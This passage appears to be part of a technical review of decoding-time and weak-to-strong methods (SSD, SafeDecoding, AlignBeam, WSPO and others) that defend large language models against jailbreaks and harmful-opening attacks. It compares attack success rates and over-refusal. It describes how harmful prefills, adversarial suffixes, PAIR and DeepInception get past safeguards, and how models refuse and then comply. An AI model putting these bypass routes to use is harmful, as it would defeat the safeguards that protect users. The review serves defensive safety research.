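As α grows, the system increasingly picks whichever token has the highest log-ratio, even if the small model would rarely write it. A token that alignment raised from one in a billion to one in a million would beat one it raised from 10% to 90%. This limit differs from the one Xiao and colleagues describe, which is the small model's own performance. Mitchell and colleagues worried about a similar problem at α = 1, where the large and small base models can assign very different probabilities to rare tokens. They tried ignoring that difference for tokens to which the aligned small model gave low probability, but this helped only slightly, and not at every setting.

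Their blending experiment suggests that a developer could limit the damage by using the small model from just before its safety training as the reference. The log-ratio would then contain little besides the effects of that training, so increasing α would not also exaggerate what earlier chat training taught the small model, such as its style. Over-refusal learned during safety training would still grow with α.

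### A new chance at every token

A model that doesn't refuse at one token can still refuse at a later one, so with a refusal probability of 0.31, the share of harmful replies that run to the end can be below 69%. If the probability were 0.31 at each of the next ten tokens, with independent draws, the model would refuse at least once 97% of the time. With the shallow small model's 0.0015, the chance of at least one refusal in a hundred tokens is only 14%, compared with 10% for the large model without any shift.

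Switching to a refusal is harder in real replies. A refusal rarely fits in the middle of a word or phrase, and each further harmful token may make the large model more likely to continue the harmful reply. The small model's log-ratio may also stop favouring refusal late in a reply, just as recovery-trained models can fail when a harmful opening is much longer than those in their training.

Whether the shift produces a refusal also depends on how the program picks tokens. In the two-option example, where "refuse" has a probability of 0.31, random sampling would nearly always produce a refusal within ten tokens. Greedy decoding, which Liu and colleagues used, always takes the most likely token, so it would never produce a refusal unless that probability rose above one half. A harmful-opening test of a logit shift therefore needs to use the same decoding settings as the deployed system.

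These chances are useful only if the small model detects harm in text that the large model wrote. Zhang and colleagues dealt with a similar mismatch in mathematics by training the small model on pairs containing one of its own answers and one of the large model's, with the correct answer preferred. On one competition set, the large model's accuracy under the shift was 63.7% with these pairs and 58.8% with pairs drawn only from the small model's answers. The equivalent for safety would be to build the small model's recovery examples from harmful openings that the large model wrote. That should raise the log-ratio for refusal in the partial replies the large model produces, though the evidence so far comes from mathematics.

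## A test of transferring deep refusal: Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding

In Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding (SSD), Wang, Zhu and Cheng gave recovery training to TinyLlama, an open chat model with 1.1 billion parameters. They then mixed its predictions into those of larger chat models during generation, without changing the larger models' weights. The larger models were Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-2-13B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, whose safety training is weaker. The researchers supplied the first 10, 20 or 40 tokens of a harmful reply and measured how often the combined system went on to give a harmful answer.

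### SafeDecoding, the starting point

SSD adapts a method that mixes two models of the same size. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, fine-tuned a copy of a chat model, the expert, on refusals of 36 harmful requests. At each token, a program shortlists the tokens that both models rank highly. It takes the top k from each model, with k just large enough for the two lists to share at least five tokens, and scores the shared ones:

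score(v) = P_original(v) + α · ( P_expert(v) − P_original(v) )

They set α to 3 and applied the formula to only the first two tokens, then let the original model continue alone. Many attacks work by changing the opening, and mixing throughout the reply would have been slower and might have made the model too cautious.

On Vicuna, this cut the success rate of adversarial suffixes from 100% to 4%, and that of DeepInception, a jailbreak that hides the request inside nested stories, from 100% to 0%. Generation took only 3–7% longer. SafeDecoding is thus a stronger form of shallow alignment, and the model can still refuse and then comply. Xu, Jiang and colleagues report that it did so in 31 of 250 replies. Their attack success rate would miss such cases, because any reply with a stock refusal phrase counts as safe.

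### Mixing two unequal models

TinyLlama is much less capable than the models it has to guide. When Wang, Zhu and Cheng used it as the expert for Llama-2-13B, a high α badly damaged the large model's mathematics, while a low α gave too little protection against harmful openings. They therefore wrote two mixing rules and a test for switching between them. The system works as follows:

1. TinyLlama drafts three tokens.
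2. The large model processes the draft in one pass and gives its own probabilities at each position.
3. At each position, the program makes a shortlist, scores it with the formula above and picks a token. If the pick matches the draft, the program moves to the next drafted token. Otherwise it keeps its own pick, discards the rest of the draft and has TinyLlama start a new one.
4. After every seven tokens, the program calculates the match ratio, the share of those tokens on which its pick matched the draft. This determines the rule for the next seven.

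Both models usually comply with a harmless request, so the match ratio is high and the program uses the intersection rule, which shortlists tokens that both models rank highly and sets α to 0.3. If none of the large model's top few choices is on the shortlist, the program uses the large model's top ten instead, so that TinyLlama cannot block a good answer.

A low match ratio suggests that the large model is complying while TinyLlama favors a refusal. The intersection rule fails in this case. After a harmful opening, the large model may rank "I" too low for it to reach the shortlist, even though TinyLlama ranks it first, and then no value of α can select it. The union rule shortlists the top ten tokens from each model and raises α to 0.8, which gives TinyLlama's probabilities four times the weight of the large model's.

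Suppose the only options are to refuse or to continue the harmful answer, and TinyLlama refuses with probability 0.90 while the large model refuses with probability 0.001. At α = 0.8, the mixture refuses with probability 0.2 × 0.001 + 0.8 × 0.90, or about 0.72. At α = 0.3, that probability is 0.27, so the program, which always picks the likelier option, would continue the harmful answer. If the large model's refusal probability were only 0.00001, the mixture at α = 0.8 would still give about 0.72, whereas with the logit shift in the earlier example, the probability of refusal fell from 0.31 to 0.004.

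The published pseudocode for SSD's switch has the two rules reversed. The paper's text and diagram both make clear that a low match ratio leads to the union.

### Results on harmful openings

The tests used the 330 HEx-PHI instructions and harmful answers from Qi and colleagues, with the Qwen-max model as judge. "Direct training" means recovery training of the large model itself. The table gives attack success rates (%) by the number of supplied tokens.

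| Large model | Defence | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | None | 33.0 | 34.2 | 34.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | SafeDecoding | 33.9 | 34.6 | 33.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | Direct training | 1.2 | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | SSD | 3.6 | 5.8 | 9.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | None | 25.2 | 32.4 | 27.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | SafeDecoding | 25.2 | 30.6 | 30.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | SSD | 3.3 | 5.5 | 8.2 |
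| Vicuna-7B | None | 68.2 | 68.8 | 65.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | SafeDecoding | 64.6 | 68.8 | 65.2 |
| Vicuna-7B | Direct training | 20.6 | 26.7 | 25.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | SSD | 10.9 | 10.3 | 14.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 46.7 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct training | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SSD | 2.5 | 5.9 | 4.7 |

SafeDecoding made almost no difference, but SSD cut the success rate by at least 70% in every test. On Llama-2-7B, SSD came close to direct training. It was behind by about four of the 330 test cases at 20 tokens and ahead by one at 40 tokens.

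The judge also scored each reply from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful), and SSD did worse on this scale. At 40 tokens, it averaged 1.85 on Llama-2-7B, compared with 1.54 for direct training, although the success rates were almost equal. One possible reason is that SSD always starts with the intersection rule and can't switch until it has written seven tokens. If the large model is very likely to continue the harmful answer, the reply will contain a few more harmful words before the refusal.

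On Vicuna, SSD beat direct training by a wide margin. Wang, Zhu and Cheng used a stronger setting for this model, α = 2 under the union rule. The score is then twice TinyLlama's probability minus Vicuna's, so a higher probability from Vicuna lowers a token's score. If the only options are refusing and continuing, and Vicuna gives continuing a probability of 100%, refusal wins when TinyLlama gives it more than 25%, compared with 62.5% at α = 0.8. The Vicuna result therefore mostly reflects how well TinyLlama learned to recover.

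The Llama-3.1 results come from an appendix and use Llama-3.2-1B as the small model. The appendix doesn't explicitly state that this small model had recovery training, but the claim that SSD transfers deep alignment to Llama-3.1 would make little sense without it. For Llama-3.1, direct training was clearly safer than SSD at every length.

The direct-training rows also replicate Qi and colleagues' main result. With 40 supplied tokens, recovery training cut attack success by 71% on Llama-2-7B, 61% on Vicuna and 95% on Llama-3.1. Qi and colleagues' figures give a 92% cut for Llama-2-7B. Recovery training works beyond the model they developed it on, but its effect varies considerably.

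Raising the intersection rule's strength, α, from 0.4 to 0.6 unexpectedly increased attack success from 5.5% to 8.2% on Llama-2-7B with 20 supplied tokens. With more of TinyLlama in the mixture, the program's choices match the draft more often, so it is slower to detect danger. Raising the union rule's α had little effect, with attack success at 6.4% for α = 0.6 and 5.2% for α = 2. The same comparison lists 4.5% for the default settings, which conflicts with the 5.8% in the main results. The 4.5% entry has the same attack success and harm score as the direct-training result, so it is probably a copying error.

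In all of these tests, the harmful text came at the start. The published settings suggest that SSD would do worse if a reply turned harmful later. SSD switches to the union rule when the match ratio is below a threshold, which starts at 0.6 and drops by 0.1 after each group of seven tokens that leaves the rule unchanged. At first, four or fewer matches out of seven cause a switch. After 35 tokens under the intersection rule, a switch requires that none of the next seven match, which is unlikely even when the models disagree, because both can predict many ordinary words. Without a switch, the reply would continue at α = 0.3, where TinyLlama cannot override the large model's confident predictions. The threshold drops because the models' predictions grow more alike as a reply gets longer, and because the researchers wanted to preserve the large model's usefulness.

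### Other jailbreaks

The ranking on Vicuna reverses for attacks that let the model write the opening of its reply. The table gives attack success rates (%) on 50 requests. In the PAIR attack, another language model keeps rewriting the prompt.

| Defence on Vicuna | PAIR | Adversarial suffix | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 86 | 58 |
| SafeDecoding | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct training | 2 | 0 | 0 |
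| SSD | 18 | 10 | 8 |

SafeDecoding nearly eliminates these attacks but doesn't help against harmful openings, so the two kinds of safety are separate. Wang, Zhu and Cheng suggest that SSD lags because TinyLlama and Vicuna have different conversational styles. SSD may also lag because it uses its weaker rule for the first seven tokens, while SafeDecoding intervenes strongly on the first two. The differences were small on the Llama-2 models, which already resisted most of these attacks.

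### What SSD costs

The main loss is in mathematics, as shown by the GSM8K scores in the table. According to the paper, these scores use ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, so they may not be the share of problems solved.

| Large model | No defence | SafeDecoding | Direct training | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 15.9 | 14.6 | 11.6 | 13.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 32.3 | 31.5 | not tested | 26.5 |
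| Vicuna-7B | 24.6 | 15.5 | 11.0 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.8 | not tested | 10.3 | 75.2 |

SSD lost less than direct training on every model where the researchers tried both, but the comparison is probably unfair to direct training. The harmless answers in Qi and colleagues' training data came from the model they were training. Wang, Zhu and Cheng say they reused those datasets for Vicuna, and their analysis suggests the answers were not Vicuna's. After direct training, Vicuna began replies with phrases like "Of course! I'm happy to help", and training on the harmless examples alone changed its style even more. Examples in Vicuna's own words should have changed it very little. If Llama-3.1-8B was also trained on answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older and weaker model, that would explain at least part of its drop from 81.8 to 10.3.

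SSD hardly increased over-refusal. Without a defence, Llama-2-7B wrongly refused 20.0% of XSTest requests, as scored by a judge model. The rate was 20.8% with SSD, 28.4% with SafeDecoding and 29.6% after direct training. The researchers did not run this test on Vicuna, where SSD's settings are more aggressive. SSD lowered helpfulness ratings on Just-Eval, a set of general instructions, by 1–3% on the three older models and by 7% on Llama-3.1.

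The drafting also made generation faster. Compared with ordinary generation, time per token fell by 8% on Vicuna, 11% on Llama-2-7B and 29% on Llama-2-13B. Speculative decoding without mixing might have been faster still.

The method could reduce ability more when the large model is larger. The match ratio falls whenever the two models disagree, whatever the reason, and a much stronger model will also disagree with TinyLlama about how to solve a hard but harmless problem. The program could then treat the problem as dangerous and let TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, write most of the solution. Wang, Zhu and Cheng lacked the hardware to test Llama-2-70B, so the largest model in the study has 13 billion parameters. The models were already old when the paper appeared in November 2025.

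### Does the depth come from TinyLlama?

Drafting alone does not pass a small model's behavior to a large one. In *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, Kadadekar (2026) trained a small draft model to prefer harmful replies, which lowered its refusal rate on AdvBench from 93% to 2%. He then used it to draft for an unmodified Llama-3.2-3B model under standard speculative decoding, where the large model determines every final token. Across 4,006 samples, the output was identical to the output with the normal draft model, as it should be in theory, because the program always picked the large model's most likely token. Any safety that SSD adds must therefore come from the mixing and the switching.

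The study did not include a control run that used a TinyLlama without recovery training, such as one trained only on plain refusals. SafeDecoding can't serve as this control because it differs from SSD in several ways at once. Its expert had learned only plain refusals, it mixed just two tokens, and it always used the intersection. The paper also doesn't report how TinyLlama performs alone on harmful openings, before or after its training.

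Without these runs, part of the drop could have another explanation. Under the union rule, a very small model supplies most of the weight, and it might write harmful answers too poor for the judge to count. One result from *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* makes it more likely that depth is responsible. When Lyu, Cai and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat further training on plain refusals alone, it remained highly vulnerable to harmful openings. An ordinary TinyLlama would presumably continue the harmful reply along with the large model, leaving no refusal to mix in. This inference is reasonable, but it would have been easy to check by running the same system with an ordinary TinyLlama.

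If recovery training is responsible, then a small model's deep refusals can carry over to the output of a system in which a model up to twelve times larger generates much of the text. The large model itself is unchanged, so without TinyLlama, Llama-2-7B would go back to failing about a third of the time, and anyone who has the weights can run it that way. "Transfer" also overstates what happens under the union rule, which is closer to handing the reply over to TinyLlama when the two models disagree.

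SSD is limited evidence about methods based on the log-ratio, because it has no reference model and uses TinyLlama's probabilities as they are. A confident refusal from TinyLlama therefore wins even if the large model gives it almost no probability, whereas the same refusal could lose under a logit shift. Both approaches need a small model that recognises harm in text it did not write. SSD gives some evidence that TinyLlama can do this, because GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the openings and the large model probably continued them for several tokens before TinyLlama took over.

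### Related methods on larger models

Two other studies combine small and large models for safety at greater scale, but neither repeats this test. In *SafeSpec*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-1.7B to draft for Qwen3-32B. A small classifier checks each drafted segment using the large model's hidden state. If it rates the segment unsafe, SafeSpec deletes it, inserts a reminder to check for harm and refuse if necessary, has the small model draft several alternatives, and keeps the one the classifier rates safest. They report a 15% reduction in attack success and about twice the normal speed on harmless requests. Because a classifier trained on the large model judges safety, the method does not transfer the small model's alignment.

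Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SecDecoding*, come closer, because they add a log-ratio. They fine-tuned a small model on refusals of 36 harmful requests plus 18 harmless examples, and added the resulting change in its token scores to a large model's. The strength of the shift varies at each token t:

α_t = 10 · ( 1 − e^(−10·d_t) ) · e^(−0.05·(t − 1))

Here d_t measures how much the two small models disagree about a set of refusal words. On versions of Qwen2-72B and Llama-3-70B without safeguards, the average success rate across seven kinds of jailbreak fell from 88% to 8% and from 90% to 12%, respectively. As in SafeDecoding, the evaluation counted any reply containing a stock refusal phrase as safe, so it would have missed replies that refused and then complied.

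The main experiments include no test with a harmful opening, and the small model learned only plain refusals. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that the two small models disagreed most over the first few tokens and less afterwards, and took this as a sign that the shift had steered the reply to safety. But shallow alignment in the small model would produce the same pattern. The last factor in the formula also limits how far into the reply the shift can act, since it lowers the maximum strength from 10 at the first token to 1 at about the 47th and 0.07 at the 101st.

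SecDecoding notes that any method of making the small model safer would fit into its system. A small model trained for recovery would disagree with its reference after a harmful opening, which would raise d_t and strengthen the shift just where the large model needs it. Running SecDecoding on harmful openings, once with such a model and once with the existing one, would test whether deep refusal passes to the large model through a log-ratio. It would also include the control that SSD lacks.

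## Borrowing only the opening tokens: AlignBeam

Since a refusal usually depends on its first few tokens, a developer could use a small aligned model for those tokens alone and let the large model write the rest. AlignBeam (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) is designed to do this for specialist models, such as medical or financial ones, that have lost their refusals in fine-tuning. The small model is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and in the main tests it steers five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Four of these come from other model families and have different vocabularies, so AlignBeam can't directly combine their scores with the small model's.

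### From one vocabulary to another

At each mixed step, the program takes the small model's 50 most likely next tokens, converts each one to text, and splits that text into tokens from the large model's vocabulary. If the result is a single token, the program scores it much as SafeDecoding does, with a weight of α on the small model's probability and 1 − α on the large model's. It then rescales the scores to sum to 1. When the two models come from different families, about 12% of the small model's tokens turn into several tokens. The default version drops these, and another version keeps the first piece. The program can't choose a token whose text is not among the small model's 50, no matter how high a probability the large model gives it.

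The mixing weight α determines how much probability the large model must give its preferred token to override the small model. Suppose the small model gives "I" a probability of 0.9, the large model favours "Sure", and each gives the other's choice almost nothing. Then "I" wins if the large model gives "Sure" a probability below 0.1 at α = 0.1, 0.3 at α = 0.25 and 0.9 at α = 0.5. A base model rarely gives its opening word a probability as high as 0.9, so raising α above 0.5 should add few refusals. Consistent with this, Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, refused 41.2% of AdvBench requests at α = 0.1, 81.0% at 0.25, 94.4% at 0.5 and 93.5% at 0.75. The main tests use 0.5.

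AlignBeam starts three candidate replies, one from each of the three highest-scoring first tokens. It extends each candidate with the best mixed token until the candidate has N tokens, usually six. The large model then finishes all three on its own. The same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model also acts as the judge, rating each candidate's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and AlignBeam returns the candidate with the lowest rating.

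The judge contributes little to refusals. Without it, AdvBench refusal on Llama-3.1-8B rose slightly, from 94.4% to 97.9%, and refusals on XSTest rose from 40.0% to 46.4%. Writing three candidates makes generation 4.6 to 6.6 times slower. A faster setting with one candidate and three mixed tokens takes about twice the normal time and keeps roughly 80% of the safety gain.

### What a few tokens change

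Chawla and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it contains any of 22 listed words and phrases, such as "I cannot" or "sorry". The table gives the refusal rate (%) on Llama-3.1-8B for different numbers of mixed tokens, with α at 0.85. Sorry-Bench is another set of harmful requests, and OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that look harmful.

| Requests | Large model alone | 0 mixed | 3 mixed | 6 mixed | 10 mixed | 20 mixed |
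|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 17.5 | 30.4 | 92.7 | 93.5 | 96.2 | 97.3 |
| HarmBench | 13.8 | 17.4 | 77.8 | 80.8 | 81.4 | 79.6 |
| Sorry-Bench | 10.9 | 18.6 | 60.0 | 61.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| XSTest | 5.6 | 9.6 | 40.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 42.7 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 11.0 | 14.7 | 22.7 | 22.8 | 23.2 | 32.4 |

The first three tokens account for nearly all of the gain, as the shallow-alignment diagnosis predicts. Qi and colleagues had already found that a base model will usually complete a refusal if it is given the opening.

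The next table gives refusal rates (%) for all five large models. WildJailbreak hides harmful requests inside longer, innocent-looking prompts.

| Large model | AdvBench, alone | AdvBench, AlignBeam | WildJailbreak, alone | WildJailbreak, AlignBeam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5 | 94.4 | 13.3 | 19.7 |
| MedLlama-3-8B | 40.2 | 91.7 | 14.1 | 16.2 |
| Finance-Llama3-8B | 29.6 | 94.8 | 42.7 | 33.2 |
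| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 11.2 | 80.6 | 11.5 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 91.9 | 95.8 | 16.1 | 20.9 |
| Average | 38.1 | 91.5 | 19.5 | 21.0 |

With the same small model, AlignBeam also raised the refusal rate of the much larger Llama-3.1-70B on AdvBench from 16.4% to 87.3%. On Qwen3-8B-Base, which needs no translation, AlignBeam improved judged safety more than proxy tuning did on most of the harmful sets.

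AlignBeam barely helped on WildJailbreak. Chawla and colleagues say this is because these attacks place the harm beyond the mixed tokens, but the small model's weakness seems at least as likely a cause. If it doesn't recognise a disguised request as harmful, it will open helpfully, and AlignBeam will transfer that opening. One of their side experiments supports this explanation. A version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on wealth-management data answered 81.4% of the WildJailbreak requests safely by itself, according to a judge model, but only 62.9% with AlignBeam. In the full results, the finance model's judged safety also fell, from 43.2% to 41.4%, although the paper says it rose and attributes the model's lower refusal rate to wording that the phrase list misses.

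The small model's over-refusal also carries over. On Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate on XSTest rose from 5.6% to 40.0%. Some of these refusals are probably correct, because the 450 XSTest prompts used here include harmful ones and the rate appears to cover the whole set. The figure is also unstable, since a separate run with the same settings gave 24.4%. On two sets with only harmless requests, refusals rose from 11.0% to 22.3% (OR-Bench-Hard) and from 10% to 26% (another set of 100 requests).

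Accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points on school mathematics for DeepSeek-Math and on medical questions for MedLlama. However, these tests used one candidate, no judge and a more permissive prompt for the small model, so they don't measure how much the safety settings reduce accuracy.

### Refusing and then answering

With the first six tokens mixed, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, a model trained to solve mathematics problems, sometimes began a refusal and then gave the harmful answer. Chawla and colleagues had to mix the first 20 tokens, which made the problem much rarer but didn't eliminate it. They don't report how often it happened at either length. They suggest that the model's training never included what should follow a sentence like "I cannot help with that", and strongly favoured answering.

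This is what can happen when a developer transfers the opening of a refusal and nothing behind it. For replies that open with a refusal, safety depends on two factors:

p(refuses and stays safe) = p(refusal opening) × p(no harmful answer | refusal opening)

AlignBeam raises the chance that a reply opens with a refusal, but whether the refusal continues depends on the large model. A base model usually continues a refusal, but one later trained to answer everything may no longer do so. If AlignBeam produces a refusal opening 95% of the time and the large model abandons 30% of those refusals, only 66.5% of replies refuse and stay safe. Counting refusal phrases would still give a refusal rate of 95%.

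Chawla and colleagues call their phrase count conservative because it misses refusals in other wording, and it can miss many. When they replaced the small Qwen model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only 7.1% of AdvBench replies counted as refusals, while a judge model rated 99.6% of them safe. But, as with SafeDecoding, the method also counts replies that refuse and then comply as refusals.

Judge models read the whole reply and should catch such cases. On average, they rated 97.2% of AdvBench replies safe with AlignBeam and 66.5% without it. These ratings are still weak evidence that the large model would keep refusing, because the software cuts many refusals short. If the mixed tokens open with a stock refusal, the large model can add at most N + 20 tokens, or 26 in the usual setting. The researchers added this sensible limit because base models tend to ramble after refusing, but it also leaves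 the model little room to start complying during the test.

None of the tests started the model's reply with harmful text. Each prompt was a single request of up to 200 tokens, and the only opening the researchers supplied was a refusal, as a baseline. When Llama-3.1-8B's replies began with "I cannot comply with that request because", it refused 97.7% of AdvBench requests, slightly more than with AlignBeam. Unlike a fixed sentence, the small model should be able to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The reported over-refusal rates are nearly the same (23.7% and 22.3% on OR-Bench-Hard), but the count presumably leaves out the supplied sentence, which contains one of the phrases counted as refusals and would make every reply count as one.

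The closest evidence on harmful openings comes from SafeDecoding, which also mixes only the first tokens. Wang and colleagues found that it gave Llama-2-7B no real protection against them. AlignBeam would probably do no better if it counted its six tokens from the start of the reply, because the harmful opening would use them up. If it instead mixed the first six tokens after the opening, a small model with recovery training might start a refusal there. In ordinary use, though, the small model has no influence after the sixth token, so even a deeply aligned one could not help if the large model turned harmful later.

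### Which small model to use

Chawla and colleagues also tried the base version of the small model, which has no alignment training. With it, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 94.4% to 69.4% on AdvBench and from 79.6% to 52.1% on HarmBench, so the small model's alignment matters. Refusal was still far above the large model's own rates of 17.5% and 15.0%.

The paper credits the remaining gain to the search over three candidates. That fits poorly with its other results, since three candidates with no mixed tokens reached only 30.4% on AdvBench, and removing the judge did not lower refusal. A more likely explanation is that the base version of the small model also tends to refuse. Qwen3-8B-Base, from the same developer, refused 91.9% of AdvBench requests by itself. The small model also normally receives a two-line safety prompt, and with the aligned version, leaving that prompt out lowered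 HarmBench refusal from 80.2% to 66.5%.

To test the effect of model size, the researchers steered Qwen2.5-7B-Base with aligned Qwen models of 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. The refusal rate on AdvBench was almost the same, at 97.7% with the smaller model and 99.2% with the larger one, but on HarmBench it was 70.7% and 94.6%. The smaller model also caused far more refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, 62.8% compared with 41.1%. It can therefore supply a refusal but is worse at judging when one is needed. Chawla and colleagues conclude that the quality of the alignment matters more than size, but the two models differ in both, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

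### Letting the large model's confidence decide

AlignBeam borrows a fixed number of tokens. *Well Begun is Half Done* (Song, Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the large model's confidence to decide when to stop borrowing. In its method, Weak-to-Strong Decoding, an aligned 3-billion-parameter model writes the beginning of the reply, and the large model calculates how likely it would have been to write each of those tokens. Once the geometric mean of these probabilities over six tokens reaches 0.8, the large model writes the rest. The small model passes on ordinary text, so the models don't need a shared vocabulary.

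The reported safety gains are large. On requests from a harmlessness dataset, a reward model scored Llama-3-70B's replies above reference replies 47.0% of the time without the method and 98.2% with it. For Gemma-2-27B, the rates were 38.4% and 98.0%. None of the three large models tested lost accuracy on GSM8K. Song and colleagues did not test harmful openings either.

A confidence rule is more flexible than a fixed six tokens because it would keep the small model writing while the large model still assigns the refusal a low probability. But a large model can be confident about how a refusal sentence ends and still give the harmful answer in the next sentence, so the rule might not have prevented DeepSeek-Math's failure.

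*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) lets the small model intervene anywhere in the reply, but only for one word at a time. The large base model writes until the probability of its most likely next token falls below a threshold (0.4 or 0.5 in the safety tests). The small aligned model then adds a word, and the large model continues. Working in whole words avoids the translation problem and prevents some mistakes, such as the large model turning the small model's "Sure" into "Surely". The small model typically supplies about 10% of the tokens.

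Fei and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the safety of replies from 1 to 5 and report that nudging made the base models much safer, though they plot the scores without listing them. They did not test replies that were given a harmful opening, where nudging might work badly. Nudging acts when the large model is uncertain, but a model in the middle of a harmful answer is often fairly sure how to continue. Lyu and colleagues found that, after the opening, base models gave the actual next token in harmful replies a probability of around 0.5. The most likely token is at least as probable, so the large model's top probability would often stay above the threshold and it would continue without help. SSD avoids this problem because its switch depends on disagreement between the two models.

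## Training a large model on a small model's implicit reward

Unlike AlignBeam, SSD and the logit shift, Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization (WSPO), which Zhu and colleagues published in 2024 and revised in 2025, changes the large model's weights to give it the small model's alignment. It trains the large model until its log-ratio matches the small model's. Zhu and colleagues did not design the method for safety or test it on harmful requests, so whether deep refusals would pass to the large model can only be inferred from the loss and from related experiments.

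### Matching two log-ratios

The method involves four models: the large model in training, a frozen copy of it from before training, the aligned small model and the small model's reference. The training texts are a fixed set of requests x, each with a preferred reply y. The loss is the squared difference between the two log-ratios:

minimise over p: E[ ( γ · log( p(y | x) / p_large,ref(y | x) ) − log( p_small(y | x) / p_small,ref(y | x) ) )² ]

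The number γ comes from the identity between reward and log-ratio. The small model's implicit reward is β_small times its log-ratio. If the large model maximised the same reward with its own penalty on drift, β_large, its log-ratio would be the small model's multiplied by β_small / β_large, minus a constant for each request. So γ is β_large / β_small. At γ = 1 the large model is trained to match the small model's log-ratio, and at γ = 0.5 it is trained to reach twice that. Lowering γ is therefore much like raising the strength α of a logit shift.

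Because the texts are fixed, a developer can compute the small models' log-ratios once and store them. The two model families can also have different vocabularies, since each model only has to score the same text.

The loss leaves out the constant log Z(x). The constant cancels in DPO, but here each reply has its own target, so omitting it changes the target. In the earlier made-up example, alignment raised the small model's probability of refusing from 0.05 to 0.95, a factor of 19, and the large model starts at 0.02. At γ = 1 the target is 0.02 × 19 = 0.38, and training would stop there. A logit shift reaches 0.88 because it rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Once γ is below about 0.75, the target exceeds 1, so training keeps raising the refusal probability towards 1. Adding the harmful reply to the dataset would also raise it. At γ = 1 that reply's target is about 0.05. The two targets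 don't sum to 1, so they cannot both hold, and the best compromise is a refusal probability of about 0.95.

### An amplification that may not be one

Zhu and colleagues used a small 1.5-billion-parameter model to train Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The large model's score rose from 39.7 to 49.6 on Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares answers to difficult user requests with a reference model's answers. The small model's score had risen only from 2.4 to 4.0. After training, the large model reached a length-corrected win rate of 47.0% on AlpacaEval 2 and scored 7.33 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation.

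Zhu and colleagues call the large model's larger gain an amplification effect but do not explain it. It may largely come from the scale used for the score. A very weak model loses nearly every comparison however well it is aligned, so its score has little room to improve. In odds, the small model improved by a factor of 1.7 (from 0.025 to 0.042) and the large one by a factor of 1.5 (from 0.66 to 0.98), so there was no amplification on that measure. Odds are only one reasonable scale, though, and a score of 2.4 is so low that a few lucky answers would change the ratio.

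Nothing in the loss would let a large model turn a small model's shallow refusals into deep ones, though the word "amplification" might suggest it. If the small model's log-ratio late in a harmful reply is 0.1, halving γ raises the target only to 0.2, which is still almost nothing. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), which proposes a different method, describes the shift as carrying only the improvements that the weak teacher realized.

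### Which texts the dataset contains

This section assumes that the small model has deep refusals. The argument is an inference from the loss and uses made-up probabilities, and no experiment has tested it.

WSPO uses the small model's log-ratio only on the texts in its dataset. The preferred reply to a harmful request is normally a plain refusal, and a shallow small model has learned to give these just as well as a deep one. The table continues the example with a large model whose refusal probability falls to 0.001 after twenty harmful tokens. If the target is above 1, training pushes the refusal probability towards 1.

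| Text in the dataset | Small model | Its log-ratio | Large model before | Target, γ = 1 | Target, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | Shallow | 2.9 | 0.02 | 0.38 | Above 1 |
| Plain refusal | Deep | 2.9 | 0.02 | 0.38 | Above 1 |
| Refusal after twenty harmful tokens | Shallow | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.0015 | 0.002 |
| Refusal after twenty harmful tokens | Deep | 3.8 | 0.001 | 0.045 | Above 1 |

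If the dataset has only plain refusals, both small models give the large model the same training signal, so it cannot learn how they differ. The signals differ only on the recovery texts, and even there a deep small model produces a weak target at γ = 1.

The large model might still generalise from plain refusals to recoveries, since training on some texts changes predictions on others. The best evidence against this is Lyu and colleagues' control run, where training on more plain refusals left Llama-2-7B-Chat highly vulnerable to harmful openings. That run used ordinary supervised training on a model that already refused harmful requests, but a squared loss on the same kind of text seems unlikely to do better.

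When recovery examples are added, the harmful fragment that opens each recovery text should count as part of the request, so that the log-ratio covers only the refusal, as the loss does in ordinary recovery training. Alignment has made the fragment less likely under the small model and the refusal after it more likely. If the fragment contributes −20 to the log-ratio and the refusal +3.8, the total is about −16. The large model can reach that total by making the harmful opening less likely, without learning to recover.

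Letting the small models write the training texts does not solve the coverage problem by itself. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) does this with a 3-billion-parameter model and its reference. At each step, a program drops tokens that the aligned small model finds much less likely than its favourite, then scores the rest:

score(v) = (1 − α) · log( p_small(v) / p_small,ref(v) ) + α · log p_small(v)

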